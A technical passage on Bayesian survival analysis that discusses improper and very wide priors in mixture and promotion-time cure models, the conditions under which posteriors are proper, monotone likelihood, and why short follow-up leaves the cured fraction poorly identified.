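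Improper priors cause similar trouble in other mixtures. *Bayesian Modal Regression based on Mixture Distributions* (2022) cites Diebolt and Robert (1994), who argue that analysts should generally avoid improper priors in mixture models. It then proves that, in its own family of two-component mixtures, an improper prior on any shape or scale parameter that belongs to only one component makes the posterior improper. In that family, a flat prior on the regression coefficients that the two components share still gives a proper posterior, under conditions on the covariates and the other priors.

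The data can never prove that a given component produced any of the observations. In the cure model, the likelihood is a sum over all possible assignments of cure labels, and the term in which all n subjects are susceptible depends on π only through the factor (1 − π)^n. Under the Haldane prior, the integral of that term alone over π is infinite.

### Why the sampler may give no warning

An analyst who overlooks all this can still run the Gibbs sampler for the mixture model with the Haldane prior. If a round produces m cured labels, the sampler draws the new π from a Beta(m, n − m) distribution. This distribution is proper whenever m is at least 1, so the program continues without an error.

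In the earlier example, with 40 events, 60 censored subjects and S_u(T) = 0.1, the most likely value of π is 0.56. At that value, the sampler labels each censored subject as cured with probability 0.93, and the chance that it labels all 60 as susceptible in one round is about 1 in 10⁶⁸. The chain would therefore produce a neat histogram centred near 0.56 for any practical run length, even though no proper posterior exists.

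Hobert and Casella showed in *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling* how convincing such output can be. They simulated 35 measurements in seven groups of five and fitted a model in which each group has a random shift from a common mean. They gave σ², the variance of the shifts, the prior density 1/σ², which makes the posterior improper, with infinite mass near σ² = 0. The sampler that Kızılaslan and Vitelli wrote for their shrinkage priors has the same fault.

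Hobert and Casella ran their chain for 15,000 rounds to allow time for problems to appear, then plotted the next 1,000. The histograms looked reasonable. They also started a chain at a variance of 10⁻⁵⁰. The variance fell to about 10⁻¹²² after 20,000 rounds, but all the chain's components were back at ordinary values by the end of a million rounds.

A Gibbs sampler's output can look normal even when the joint posterior is improper, because every step can still draw from a proper distribution. Hobert and Casella proved that the chain is then "null", meaning that the probability of finding it in any bounded region around its starting point tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. But this result describes the limit, and a finite run can stay in a sensible region from beginning to end, especially if a deep valley in the posterior density separates that region from the infinite mass.

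Convergence checks are not much use here, because they assume that the chain has a distribution to converge to and test only when it has got there. Hobert and Casella tried to design checks specifically for null chains, but found that they worked mainly when the trouble was already obvious. They also identified published analyses with improper posteriors. One team knew that its posterior was improper, ran the sampler anyway, and saw no sign of the problem in the output.

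They advise proving that the posterior is proper before sampling, or else using proper priors. To express ignorance about regression coefficients, they suggest a normal prior with a very large variance. Such a prior works well in the linear models they studied, but in a mixture cure model it can be almost as bad as a flat prior.

### Very wide normal priors

Consider a different sample of 100 subjects, with 30 events and 70 subjects censored at time T. Suppose we know that S_u(T) = 0.6, so only 40% of the susceptible have had the event by then. The likelihood is

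L(π) ∝ (1 − π)³⁰ (0.6 + 0.4π)⁷⁰

The likelihood peaks at π = 0.25, because 30 events are 40% of 75 susceptible subjects. At π = 0 it is still 11.5% of its peak value, so the data are only mild evidence against a cured share of zero.

Now give the log-odds of cure a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Numerical integration gives these results, with a flat prior on π for comparison:

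| Prior | Prior probability that π is below 5% | Posterior probability that π is below 5% | Posterior mean of π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat on π | 5% | 3% | 25% |
| Normal on log-odds, σ = 1.5 | 2% | 2% | 25% |
| Normal on log-odds, σ = 10 | 38% | 42% | 13% |
| Normal on log-odds, σ = 100 | 49% | 89% | 2.4% |
| Normal on log-odds, σ = 1,000 | 50% | 99% | 0.3% |

All five priors are proper, and so are all five posteriors. But an analyst who chose σ = 100 to be neutral would report that almost nobody is cured, even though a cured share of 25% fits the data best.

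The cause is the shape of the wide prior on the scale of π. With σ = 100, about 49% of the prior mass lies below a cured share of 5%, another 49% lies above 95%, and only 2% lies in between. The 30 events rule out cured shares above 95%. The likelihood peaks between 5% and 95%, but below 5% it is still 12% to 25% of that peak. Because the prior puts so much more mass below 5% than in the middle range, most of the posterior mass also lies below 5%.

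For large σ, the posterior odds that π is below 5% are roughly 1.25σL(0)/A, where A is the area above that 5% point under the likelihood plotted against the log-odds. Here A/L(0) is 14.7. The odds grow in proportion to σ, so as σ goes to infinity, all the posterior mass moves to a cured share of zero. The flat prior is the limit of these priors, and its improper posterior is the limiting case of this shift toward zero.

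Statisticians know the same pattern from hypothesis testing as the Bartlett–Lindley effect, after two papers of 1957. Suppose one hypothesis fixes a parameter at a single value and the other gives it a wide prior. The wider that prior is, the more of its mass falls where the data would be very improbable. For any given data set, widening the prior enough will make the posterior favour the fixed value as strongly as one likes. In the mixture cure model, a wide normal prior on the log-odds creates such a test, even if the analyst didn't intend one, because nearly half of the prior mass sits at a cured share of practically zero and little of it covers plausible shares.

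With long follow-up, the effect disappears for any prior an analyst might use. In the sample with 40 events and S_u(T) = 0.1, the likelihood at π = 0 is about 10⁻³³ of its peak. σ would have to be about 10³² to put half of the posterior below a cured share of 5%, whereas σ = 13 is enough in the sample with short follow-up.

Very wide priors appear to be safe for the E1690 melanoma trial. Yin and Ibrahim gave all the regression coefficients normal priors with a standard deviation of 100, then repeated the analysis with 1,000. The intercept of the regression for the cured share went from 0.526 to 0.530 and the treatment coefficient from −0.238 to −0.245. These changes are tiny compared with the posterior standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.21. They averaged over five model forms, only one of which was the mixture model. The survival curves plateau, so the likelihood of a zero cured share is presumably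 far too small for even the wider prior to matter. But the stability of the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chain that starts near the peak can stay there under either prior, even if most of the posterior mass lies elsewhere.

Wide normal priors are common software defaults. The package by Papastamoulis and Milienos, for example, uses a standard deviation of 10. The package's coefficients act on the logarithm of ϑ instead of the log-odds, but the effect on the cured share is similar. In the promotion-time member of their family of models, where the cured share is exp(−ϑ), the default prior gives a subject whose covariates are all zero a 46% chance of a cured share below 5% and a 38% chance of one above 95%.

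*A Bayesian hierarchical mixture cure modelling framework* (2024), a study of metastatic melanoma, used a narrow prior instead. It centred a normal prior for the log-odds just below zero and chose the width to give the cured share about a 10% chance of exceeding 0.6 and a 1% chance of exceeding 0.7. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.4. The study describes this prior as relatively weak, but the prior gives a cured share below 5% a probability of less than one in a billion. The study also mentions the alternative of a Beta prior directly on π, which makes the assumption easier to see. On either scale, it helps to look at the distribution the prior implies for the cured share before fitting the model.

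### Coefficients that run to infinity

The flat prior fails even when the likelihood has an ordinary peak, as it does in both samples of 100. Some samples have no such peak. Suppose again that 40% of susceptible subjects are expected to have had the event by T, but 40 or more of all 100 subjects have had it. The best-fitting cured share is then zero, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the log-odds is minus infinity. If the true cured share were 10%, this would happen in more than a fifth of samples.

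If no treated patient in a trial has had the event by the end of follow-up, the best-fitting cured share in the treated arm is 1, and the treatment coefficient goes to plus infinity.

This is monotone likelihood, in which the likelihood keeps rising as a coefficient moves in one direction and so has no maximum at a finite value. Almeida, Mayrink and Colosimo (2023), in *Bayesian solution to the monotone likelihood in the standard mixture cure model*, associate it with small samples and heavy censoring. In logistic regression the same problem is called separation, and it occurs when the covariates divide those with the outcome from those without it. Rahman and Sultana (2017), in *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction*, point out that it can occur even in a large sample if the predictors are strong enough.

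A simulation in *On Stability of Mixture Cure Models*, by Bao, Han and Shao, shows how often this can affect a small trial. They generated 500 datasets, each with 30 treated subjects and 30 controls, true cured shares of 27% and 12%, and about 42% of subjects censored. They fitted a mixture cure model to each dataset with a widely used R package that applies the EM algorithm. The true coefficient for the effect of treatment on being susceptible was −1. The estimates ranged from about −20 to 20 and averaged −3.3, and 54 of the 500 fell between −20 and −17. Estimates that extreme most likely occurred because the algorithm stopped while they were diverging to infinity.

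Bao and colleagues then added a Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 2.5 to the logistic part of the model. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped, with much heavier tails than a normal. The estimates now ranged from −4.2 to 1.9 and averaged −0.96, and their variance fell from 46 to below 1. With 200 subjects, the prior reduced the variance from 3.3 to 0.44. The comparison somewhat favours the prior, because the true coefficients, 2 and −1, are both within 2.5 of its centre. Still, few covariates in medicine have effects large enough for this prior to distort them badly.

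A prior that works well for a treatment effect may be less suitable for the intercept. With this Cauchy prior on the log-odds of cure in the short follow-up sample, the posterior mean of the cured share is 20%, and the posterior probability that the share is below 5% is 16%, compared with 3% under the flat prior on π. The Cauchy prior's heavy tails cause some of the same problems as a wide normal prior.

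David Firth introduced the other common remedy in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood estimates. It multiplies the likelihood by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely data from the model would determine the parameters. This factor is the Jeffreys prior, so Firth's estimate is the peak of the corresponding posterior. When a coefficient becomes extreme, further changes in it have almost no effect on the data, so the information shrinks towards zero and the penalised likelihood falls.

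The calculation is simple for the short follow-up sample, where the cured share is the only unknown. On the scale of π, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to

1/√[(1 − π)(0.6 + 0.4π)]

This density is finite at π = 0 and infinite at π = 1, but the area under it is finite, so the posterior is proper. The posterior puts 3% of its mass below a cured share of 5%, and its mean is 25%, nearly the same as with the flat prior on π.

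Firth's point estimate moves more because it is the peak on the log-odds scale. With 30 events it is 28%, compared with 25% from maximum likelihood. With 40 events, maximum likelihood gives a cured share of zero and Firth's method gives 11%. The estimate is finite, but most of that 11% comes from the penalty, and a report ought to make this clear.

Xu, Briollais and colleagues (2025), in *Accommodating the Analysis Model in Multiple Imputation*, needed such a penalty for a cohort of 887 women with breast cancer that had not spread to the lymph nodes. More than 85% had no recurrence during up to 15 years of follow-up, which left few events for estimating the effects of several tumour markers. A third of the patients were also missing a measurement of a marker needed to classify their tumour, so the researchers had to fit the model to many copies of the data with the missing values filled in,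 and any copy could produce an infinite estimate.

In simulations, combining the penalty with this way of filling in missing values gave less bias and better interval coverage than dropping the incomplete cases. Xu and colleagues also replaced the usual symmetric intervals, which rely on the curvature at the peak, with intervals based on the whole shape of the penalised likelihood. In their earlier simulations, the replacement intervals always had finite endpoints.

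*On estimation for accelerated failure time models* applies Firth's penalty to ordinary survival models, in which nobody is cured, but leaves the intercept and scale parameter unpenalised because this improves the predicted survival probabilities. Doing the same in the cure regression of a mixture model, with a proper prior for the covariate effects and a flat one for the intercept, would again make the posterior improper.

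## When flat priors are safe in the promotion-time model

A flat prior fails in the mixture cure model because the likelihood stays above a positive constant as the cured share goes to zero. If F is known, the likelihood in the promotion-time model goes to zero at both extremes. It is proportional to θ^d exp(−θΣF(t_i)), where d is the number of events. The factor θ^d goes to zero as θ goes to 0 and everyone is cured, and the exponential factor goes to zero as θ goes to infinity and nobody is cured.

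In the earlier sample, there were 30 events and 70 subjects were censored at time T. Suppose T is two years, and 15 of the events came at six months, ten at one year and five at 18 months. If each cell has a constant hazard of 0.255 a year, F(T) is 0.4, ΣF(t_i) is 33.6 and the best-fitting cured share is 41%. At a cured share of 5%, the likelihood is about 10⁻¹⁵ of its peak, compared with 25% in the mixture model with S_u(T) = 0.6.

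The gap is so large because a cured share of 5% means an average of three cells per patient. If each cell has a 40% chance of acting by year two, the promotion-time model predicts that only exp(−3 × 0.4), or 30%, of patients will still be event-free, but 70% are. The mixture model with the same cured share predicts 62%.

### The conditions

In practice F is unknown and θ depends on covariates. Let θ_i = exp(x_iβ) with a flat prior on the k coefficients in β, and let F be a Weibull distribution, F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt^α). The scale parameter λ governs how fast the cells act. The shape parameter α governs whether their hazard rises or falls with time, and α = 1 gives a constant hazard λ. Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha's 1999 theorem covers this case. The posterior is proper if three things hold:

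- The covariate rows x_i of the subjects who had the event have full rank, meaning that k of those rows are linearly independent.
- The prior on λ is proper.
- The prior on α is independent of λ and has density proportional to α^(ν−1)e^(−τα), with τ > 0 and ν > −d.

For positive ν, the prior on the shape parameter α is an ordinary Gamma distribution. For ν between −d and 0, the prior has infinite mass near α = 0, so even the prior on α may be improper.

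Tong extends the theorem to log-logistic, Gompertz and gamma distributions, but introduces the Weibull result as if it held for any latency prior, proper or not. The result fails under a flat prior on log λ, as shown below.

### Why they are enough

The proof bounds the likelihood one subject at a time. A censored subject contributes exp(−θF(t)), which is at most 1. A subject with an event contributes

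θ f(t) exp(−θF(t)) = [f(t)/F(t)] · z e^(−z), with z = θF(t)

and since ze^(−z) never exceeds 1/e, this contribution is at most f(t)/(eF(t)), whatever θ is.

Now choose k events with linearly independent rows. Apply the bound to the other d − k events, and for the chosen ones replace the coefficients by the k numbers u = x_iβ. The integral over β then splits into k separate integrals, each of which has a finite value:

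∫ e^u f(t) exp(−e^u F(t)) du = f(t)/F(t)

The integral of the likelihood over all the coefficients is therefore at most a constant times the product of f(t_i)/F(t_i) over the events. For the Weibull distribution,

f(t)/F(t) = (α/t) · y/(e^y − 1), with y = λt^α

The last fraction is less than 1, so the product is at most α^d divided by the product of the event times. This bound does not contain λ, so it stays finite when averaged over a proper prior on λ. The remaining integral, of α^(d+ν−1)e^(−τα), is finite when ν > −d and τ > 0.

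### Other latency distributions

The log-logistic and gamma distributions satisfy the same bound, f(t)/F(t) ≤ α/t, so the same conditions work for them. The Gompertz distribution, with hazard αe^(ct), does not satisfy it, because f(t)/F(t) approaches the positive value ce^(ct)/(e^(ct) − 1) as α goes to 0. Tong's Gompertz theorem allows any ν above −d, but for ν ≤ 0 the posterior keeps the prior's infinite mass near α = 0. Tong calls α the shape parameter, but here it multiplies the whole hazard, so it needs a proper prior for the same reason that λ does in the Weibull. The mistake does not affect Tong's data analysis, which uses ν = 1.

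Liu and Roy, in *Analysis of Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, apply the argument to a more flexible family in which the hazard can rise and then fall. They fix the location and scale and put a uniform prior between −1 and 1 on the shape. Their theorem requires full rank and event times that all exceed e, about 2.72. The second condition depends on the unit of time, so an event at six months meets it when time is measured in months but not in years. A tighter bound on f/F lowers the threshold to 1/e, about 0.37.

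### Too few events, or events in the wrong places

If nobody has had the event, the likelihood is exp(−θΣF(t_i)), which rises to 1 as θ goes to 0. Under a flat prior on log θ, the posterior therefore has infinite mass near θ = 0, where everyone is cured.

A trial with hundreds of events can still fail in the same way if none of them occurred in the treated arm. Every subject with an event has the row (1, 0), with 1 for the intercept and 0 for treatment, so the rows have rank one, but there are two coefficients. This is the monotone likelihood problem again, and a flat prior does not fix it in either model.

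Full rank is sufficient but not necessary. If a drug has three dose levels coded −1, 0 and 1, and all the events happen at the middle dose, the event rows again have rank one. But raising the dose coefficient makes θ very large for censored subjects at the high dose, and lowering it does the same at the low dose. The likelihood falls to zero in both directions, so with suitable latency priors the posterior is proper.

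### A flat prior on the latency scale

The proper prior on λ is the condition that analysts are most likely to break, because an analyst who wants to be neutral about θ will probably want to be neutral about λ too. Suppose that α = 1 and that both log θ and log λ have flat priors. For small λ, F(t) is close to λt, and

exp(−θF(t)) ≈ exp(−θλt)

When λ is small, the survival curve depends almost entirely on the product θλ, so doubling θ and halving λ barely changes it. The approximation improves as λ shrinks, and in the limit the model is an ordinary survival model with hazard θλ in which nobody is cured. Plotted against log θ and log λ, the likelihood therefore has a ridge that extends to infinity without losing height, so its integral over these two parameters is infinite for every sample.

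In the promotion-time model, the likelihood can level off above zero as the number of cells grows, but only if the cells also become slower. A proper prior on λ limits how slow they can get.

With a very wide proper prior on the hazard, the posterior is proper but can still concentrate near a cured share of zero. Suppose the hazard in the sample of 100 is unknown, log θ keeps its flat prior, and log λ has a normal prior centred on a hazard of one a year. The data fit best with a cured share a little above 40%. The posterior probability of a cured share below 5% is about 1% when the prior standard deviation is 1, 76% when it is 10, and 97% when it is 100. Tong's "noninformative" Weibull analysis of E1684 uses a normal prior with a variance of 10,000, which is a standard deviation of 100. E1684 had more follow-up than this sample, which offers some protection.

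Even a sensible-looking prior on λ can leave θ without a posterior mean. With an exponential prior on λ, the posterior is proper, but when λ is small the average θ is proportional to 1/λ, and the integral of 1/λ near zero is infinite. A sampler will still return an average, but it will vary erratically between runs. The cured share exp(−θ) always has a mean because it lies between 0 and 1, so it is safer to report.

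### Putting the proper prior on θ instead

Kim, Xi and Chen (2009), in *A New Latent Cure Rate Marker Model for Survival Data*, close the ridge from the other end. Their model sorts patients into hidden risk groups, each with its own θ, and lets the cells' hazard take a different constant value λ_j in each time interval. They allow the improper prior density 1/λ_j, which is flat on the log hazard, and a flat prior on the coefficients that link covariates to the hazard. (These are latency coefficients. In this model the covariates do not enter log θ.)

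Their theorem requires at least one event in every interval, and in at least one interval the covariate rows of the subjects with events must have full rank. It also requires the prior on the largest θ to fall off exponentially, like e^(−bθ) with b > 0. That prior may still have infinite mass near zero, because the observed events keep the posterior mass there finite.

The factor exp(−θF(t)) is at most 1, so dropping it bounds the likelihood above by θ^d times that of an ordinary survival analysis of the events alone. The exponential tail of the prior on θ makes the integral of θ^d finite, and the conditions on events and covariates make the integral of the remaining likelihood finite.

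The analyst can therefore use a flat prior on the number of cells or on their speed, but not on both. In the sample of 100, the posterior probability of a cured share below 5% drops from 97% to 6% when the density e^(−θ), which is flat on the cured share, replaces the flat prior on log θ and the prior standard deviation of log λ stays at 100.

### The shape prior

The condition ν > −d is exact for the Weibull distribution. As α goes to 0, F(t) approaches the same constant at every t and each event density shrinks in proportion to α, so the likelihood shrinks like α^d. With ν = −d, the product of prior and likelihood therefore behaves like 1/α near zero, and its integral is infinite. Nobody would choose such a prior in practice, because ν would have to decrease with each new event.

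The requirement τ > 0 matters when α is large and the Weibull density becomes a narrow spike. If a clinic records every event at the one-year visit and follow-up ends there, a spike at one year fits better as α grows, and the likelihood has no upper limit. The factor e^(−τα) offsets this growth. In a model without covariates, two different event times are enough to prevent it.

Because the posterior can be improper for so many reasons, the short versions of the theorem in later papers are misleading. Yin and Ibrahim write that the posterior for β in the promotion-time model is "always proper" under a uniform improper prior. In *A latent promotion time cure rate model using dependent tail-free mixtures*, Li and Lee (2017) say that the model avoids the mixture model's drawback, but they give no conditions. A reader who relied on either statement could put flat priors on every parameter and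 get an improper posterior from any data set.

### Why the mixture theorem does not carry over

The two models behave differently even though algebra turns each into the other. The mixture theorem assumes that the survival function of the susceptible, S_u(t), depends only on the latency parameters, but when we rewrite the promotion-time model as a mixture, S_u(t) contains θ and therefore β. The theorem's proof compares the likelihood with that of a model in which everyone is susceptible, and this second likelihood must stay fixed as β changes. In the rewritten model it changes with β. As θ grows, S_u(t) goes to zero at every t where F(t) is positive, and so does the lower bound.

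A model that Cooner and co-workers published in 2007, and that Kim and colleagues describe, isolates the difference. It starts from the same Poisson number of cells with mean θ = exp(xβ), and in one version relapse happens when a randomly chosen cell acts, rather than when the first one does. The survival function is then

e^(−θ) + (1 − e^(−θ))(1 − F(t))

This is a mixture model with the same cured share, exp(−θ), as the promotion-time model, but a flat prior on β now gives an improper posterior for every sample. If θ = 10 and F(T) = 0.4, the promotion-time model predicts that 2% of patients are event-free at T, because the first of ten or so cells acts early. If a randomly chosen cell determines the event time instead, 60% are event-free however many cells there are, so large values of θ never conflict with the data.

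Whether a flat prior is safe depends on an assumption about how the cured share is linked to the timing of events. Yin and Ibrahim found that samples the size of E1690 are seldom enough to test that assumption. Choosing the promotion-time model because it allows a flat prior therefore means making a medical assumption for mathematical convenience.

### Adding an earlier trial

The same link helps when an analyst builds a power prior from an earlier trial. With a flat initial prior, the power prior is always improper in the mixture model, but Tong proves that it can be proper in the promotion-time model. The conditions are stricter than those for a proper posterior. The earlier trial's event rows must have full rank, the prior on λ must be proper, and the prior on α must be an ordinary Gamma.

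If the weight a0 on the earlier trial is also unknown, the power prior must meet one more condition to be proper. Tong gives a0 a Beta prior with density proportional to a0^(δ−1)(1 − a0)^(κ−1) and requires δ to exceed k, the number of coefficients. As a0 goes to 0, the earlier likelihood raised to the power a0 flattens out, and the prior on β becomes flat again. The area under it grows like 1/a0^k, so the Beta density has to shrink fast enough to compensate. With an intercept and coefficients for treatment, age and sex, δ must be above 4. A flat prior on a0 has δ = 1, so it makes the power prior improper even when the intercept is the only coefficient.

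### What the priors imply about the cured share

A proper posterior is not necessarily a neutral one. To see what a prior on θ assumes, convert it to a prior on the cured share exp(−θ). An exponential prior with mean 1 on θ is flat on the cured share, but most other common choices do not come close to that:

| Prior | Cured share below 1% | Between 1% and 99% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ exponential with mean 1 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
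| log θ normal, σ = 1 | 6% | 94% | under 0.1% |
| log θ normal, σ = 10 | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| log θ normal, σ = 100 | 49% | 2% | 48% |
| θ Gamma with a = b = 0.01 | 3% | 6% | 92% |

All the normal priors have mean 0. The row with σ = 100 is the prior that Yin and Ibrahim used for E1690. In the promotion-time member of their family, that prior puts nearly all its probability on almost everyone or almost nobody being cured among patients with all covariates at zero. The Gamma prior with a = b = 0.01, a traditional vague choice for positive parameters, puts nearly all its probability on almost everyone being cured.

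These extremes affect the posterior less here than in the mixture model. When F is known, a moderate number of events is enough to outweigh the prior. In the sample with 30 events and a hazard fixed at 0.255, the posterior mean of the cured share is 41.5% with a flat prior on log θ and 41.4% with a flat prior on the cured share. Flat priors become a problem when the hazard is also uncertain, because large values of θ are then compatible with the data again.

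Even a prior with a stated centre can imply cured shares far from that centre. In the single-risk-group version of their model, Kim and colleagues gave θ a Gamma prior whose mean corresponds to a cured share of 50% and whose standard deviation is 2.5 times that mean. A Gamma distribution that wide concentrates near zero, where the cured share is close to 100%. The average cured share under this prior is 77%, and half of the prior mass lies above 96%.

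In a study of 1,235 men who had surgery for prostate cancer, 261 of whom had a recurrence, the data seem to have been strong enough that the choice of prior mattered little. The researchers preferred a version of the model with three risk groups. Changing the groups' nominal prior shares from 90%, 50% and 10% to 70%, 50% and 30% moved their estimated cured shares by at most half a percentage point. The researchers report similar results for prior widths from 0.5 to 10 times the mean.

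## Why short follow-up leaves the cured share to the prior

In the sample with 30 events and 70 subjects censored at time T, the mixture cure model fitted best with a cured share of 25%. That estimate took S_u(T), the share of the susceptible still event-free at T, as known to be 0.6. If S_u(T) were 0.5, the best-fitting cured share would be 40%, and if it were 0.1, the best-fitting share would be 67%. In practice, analysts have to estimate both S_u(T) and the cured share from the same follow-up. When follow-up is short, many pairs of values fit about equally well, and the prior determines which of them the posterior favors.

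### Bounds without a latency model

Imagine a study so large that it gives the population survival curve S(t) exactly up to time T. Take any π between 0 and S(T), and let

S_u(t) = [S(t) − π] / (1 − π) for t ≤ T

This function starts at 1, never rises and is at least zero at T, so it can be the first part of a survival function. After T it can fall to zero in any way. Putting it into π + (1 − π)S_u(t) gives back S(t) exactly, whichever π we chose. The cured share cannot exceed S(T), because all the cured are event-free at T. So if the latency distribution is unrestricted, we can learn from the data only that π lies between 0 and S(T). Statisticians call this range an identification region. They call a parameter partially identified when unlimited data would narrow it to a region but not to a point.

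The promotion-time model has the same bounds. In that model, θF(T) = −ln S(T) and F(T) is at most 1, so the cured share exp(−θ) is at most S(T).

Longer follow-up lowers S(T) and with it the upper bound, but the lower bound stays at zero.

An analyst who takes the final height of a Kaplan–Meier curve as the cured share is choosing the largest cured share that fits the data. Ibi and Omori (2026), in *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up*, simulated trials with exponential event times in which 22% of susceptible patients had not had the event when follow-up ended at 3,000 days. The true cured share was 20%, but the final height of the curve averaged 38%. Adding patients would not have corrected the overestimate, because the final height converges to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.22, or about 38%, as the sample grows.

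### Identification from the shape of the curve

A parametric latency distribution removes the ambiguity, at least formally. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues distinguish two meanings of identifiability. In the first, a model is identifiable if no two different pairs of π and S_u produce the same population curve at all t ≥ 0. Hanin and Huang (2014), in *Identifiability of cure models revisited*, gave general conditions for this, and mixture models with Weibull, log-logistic, gamma or log-normal latency satisfy them. In the second, the data that a study can collect must determine a single set of parameters. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues write that this requires follow-up to last longer than every susceptible subject's event time.

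For a simple parametric family, that requirement is too strict in theory. With exponential latency, the population curve starts with slope −(1 − π)λ and second derivative (1 − π)λ². The absolute value of their ratio is λ, which then gives π, so the first week of a perfectly measured curve would be enough to determine the cured share. But the estimate would depend on the exponential form holding for decades that nobody has observed.

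Covariates can identify the cured share in a similarly fragile way. Li, Taylor and Sy (2001) showed in *Identifiability of cure models* that the standard mixture model is identified unless latency is the same for everyone and the cured share is an arbitrary function of a covariate. Suppose, for example, that 10% of one group and 20% of another have had the event by T, and that the common latency distribution is unrestricted. The susceptible shares could be 10% and 20%, or 50% and 100%, because the data fix only their ratio. A logistic regression on a continuous covariate rules out rescaling the shares like this, because halving a logistic curve does not produce another logistic curve. But few analysts have evidence that the logistic form is accurate enough to support such an inference. If the only covariate is treatment or control, a logistic regression does not restrict the shares, so the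 model is still not identified when latency is the same for everyone.

### Two accounts of the same first year

Suppose a study follows everyone for one year. In one scenario, nobody is cured and events occur at a constant rate of 0.10 a year, so 9.5% of subjects have the event. In another, half are cured and events occur among the susceptible half at a constant rate of 0.21 a year, which also gives 9.5%.

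The two accounts differ slightly in when the events occur. If nobody is cured, the population hazard stays at 10% a year. If half are cured, it falls from 10.6% to 9.4% over the year as susceptible subjects leave the group at risk. With 200 subjects there are about 19 events, far too few to detect this decline. If the first account is true, its log-likelihood is higher by 0.01 on average, which multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.01. An average difference of 3, which multiplies the odds by 20, would require about 61,000 subjects.

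The next table gives the same comparison for longer studies, with the rate in the half-cured account refitted each time.

| Follow-up | Had the event, if nobody is cured | Expected log-likelihood difference with 200 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5% | 0.01 |
| 2 years | 18% | 0.09 |
| 5 years | 39% | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 63% | 21 |

After ten years, 63% of subjects have had the event, but the half-cured account predicts that at most 50% ever will. The odds against that account are about a billion to one. The study would need about 430,000 subjects to get the same evidence from one year of follow-up.

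The expected difference is proportional to the number of subjects, but in a short study it grows roughly with the cube of the follow-up time. Doubling the follow-up gives about twice as many events and spreads them over twice the time, and the power to detect a declining rate depends on the square of that spread.

### The posterior along the ridge

When λT is small, an event contributes about (1 − π)λ to the likelihood, and a subject censored at t contributes about exp(−(1 − π)λt). Write c for (1 − π)λ, the event rate in the whole population at the start. With d events and W years of observation in total, the likelihood is approximately

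L ≈ c^d e^(−cW)

When follow-up is short, the likelihood depends on the cured share π and the event rate λ among the uncured almost entirely through c = (1 − π)λ. The likelihood surface therefore has a ridge along which c is constant. If c is 0.1, the ridge passes through a cured share of zero with rate 0.1, a cured share of 50% with rate 0.2, and a cured share of 90% with rate 1.

To find the posterior along the ridge, replace λ by c/(1 − π). A small change in c corresponds to a change in λ that is 1/(1 − π) times as large, so the joint prior density of π and c is p(π) · p_λ(c/(1 − π)) / (1 − π), where p(π) and p_λ are the priors on the cured share and the rate. Multiplying by a likelihood that contains only c does not change how this density varies with π. For any given c, then,

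p(π | c, data) ∝ p(π) · p_λ(c/(1 − π)) / (1 − π)

Suppose p_λ is proportional to 1/λ, which is a flat prior on ln λ. Then p_λ(c/(1 − π)) is proportional to (1 − π)/c. The factors of 1 − π cancel, so the posterior for π equals its prior, p(π). The prior on λ is improper, but the posterior is proper if p(π) is proper and at least one event has occurred.

Any other latency prior changes the distribution of π. For example, a constant density for λ multiplies p(π) by 1/(1 − π) and so favours large cured shares. Suppose 200 subjects are followed for a year, 19 have the event at an average time of 0.49 years, and the prior on π is flat. Under the full likelihood, the posterior mean of the cured share is 44% with p_λ ∝ 1/λ, 55% with an exponential prior on λ with mean 1 per year, and 32% with an exponential prior with mean 0.1 per year. An analyst who expects susceptible people to have the event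 quickly can validly conclude from a low event rate that few people are susceptible, but the information about cure comes from the prior belief about speed.

As Florens and Simoni (2021) describe in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, an unidentified parameter has the same prior and posterior distribution given the identified quantity, which here is c. Data can still change the parameter's overall distribution if its prior depends on the identified quantity. Here, π depends on c under the two exponential priors but not under the prior 1/λ.

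On the promotion-time model's ridge, where c = θλ is constant, the posterior for θ is proportional to p(θ) · p_λ(c/θ)/θ. If the prior on λ is proportional to 1/λ, the factor p_λ(c/θ)/θ is constant, so the posterior for θ is again the same as its prior.

### More subjects or more time

The next table shows the posterior mean of the cured share under three priors after different studies. In each study, nobody is actually cured, the event rate is 0.10 a year, and the numbers and times of events match their expected values. The latency prior is always 1/λ.

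| Prior on π | Before the data | 200 subjects, 1 year | 20,000 subjects, 1 year | 200 subjects, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 50% | 44% | 24% | 10% |
| Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |

After one year of follow-up with 200 subjects, the posterior mean of the cured share equals the prior mean under both informative priors. Under the flat prior, it falls to 44%, mainly because about 90% of subjects are still event-free, which makes a cured share above that level very unlikely. After ten years, all three posterior means are closer to the true value of zero, but the mean under the Beta(5, 5) prior is still 20%.

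Increasing the number of subjects a hundredfold helps less than extending follow-up tenfold, and the benefit depends on the exponential assumption. The larger one-year study adds information by measuring more precisely how steady the event rate is during the year. But a Weibull latency distribution with a shape parameter of 0.96 and nobody cured gives nearly the same declining rate as an exponential one with half the subjects cured. The two survival curves stay within 0.05 of a percentage point of each other throughout the first year, yet by year ten 40% of subjects are event-free under the Weibull model and 56% under the exponential one. An analyst who let the shape vary would therefore lose most of the information added by the extra 19,800 subjects.

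If the latency distribution is unrestricted, adding subjects only makes the estimate of S(T), the share still event-free at the end of follow-up, more precise. The cured share could still be anywhere from 0 to S(T). Even with unlimited subjects, that range would be 0 to 90.5% after one year of follow-up and 0 to 37% after ten.

### How long is long enough

In the 1990s, Ross Maller and Xian Zhou gave the condition τ_F ≤ τ_G for sufficient follow-up. Here τ_F is the latest time at which a susceptible subject can have the event, and τ_G is the longest time the study can follow anyone. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) explains that the final height of the Kaplan–Meier curve converges to the cured share in large samples if and only if this condition holds. Every susceptible subject has then had the event by the end of follow-up, so the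 identification region shrinks to the single point S(T).

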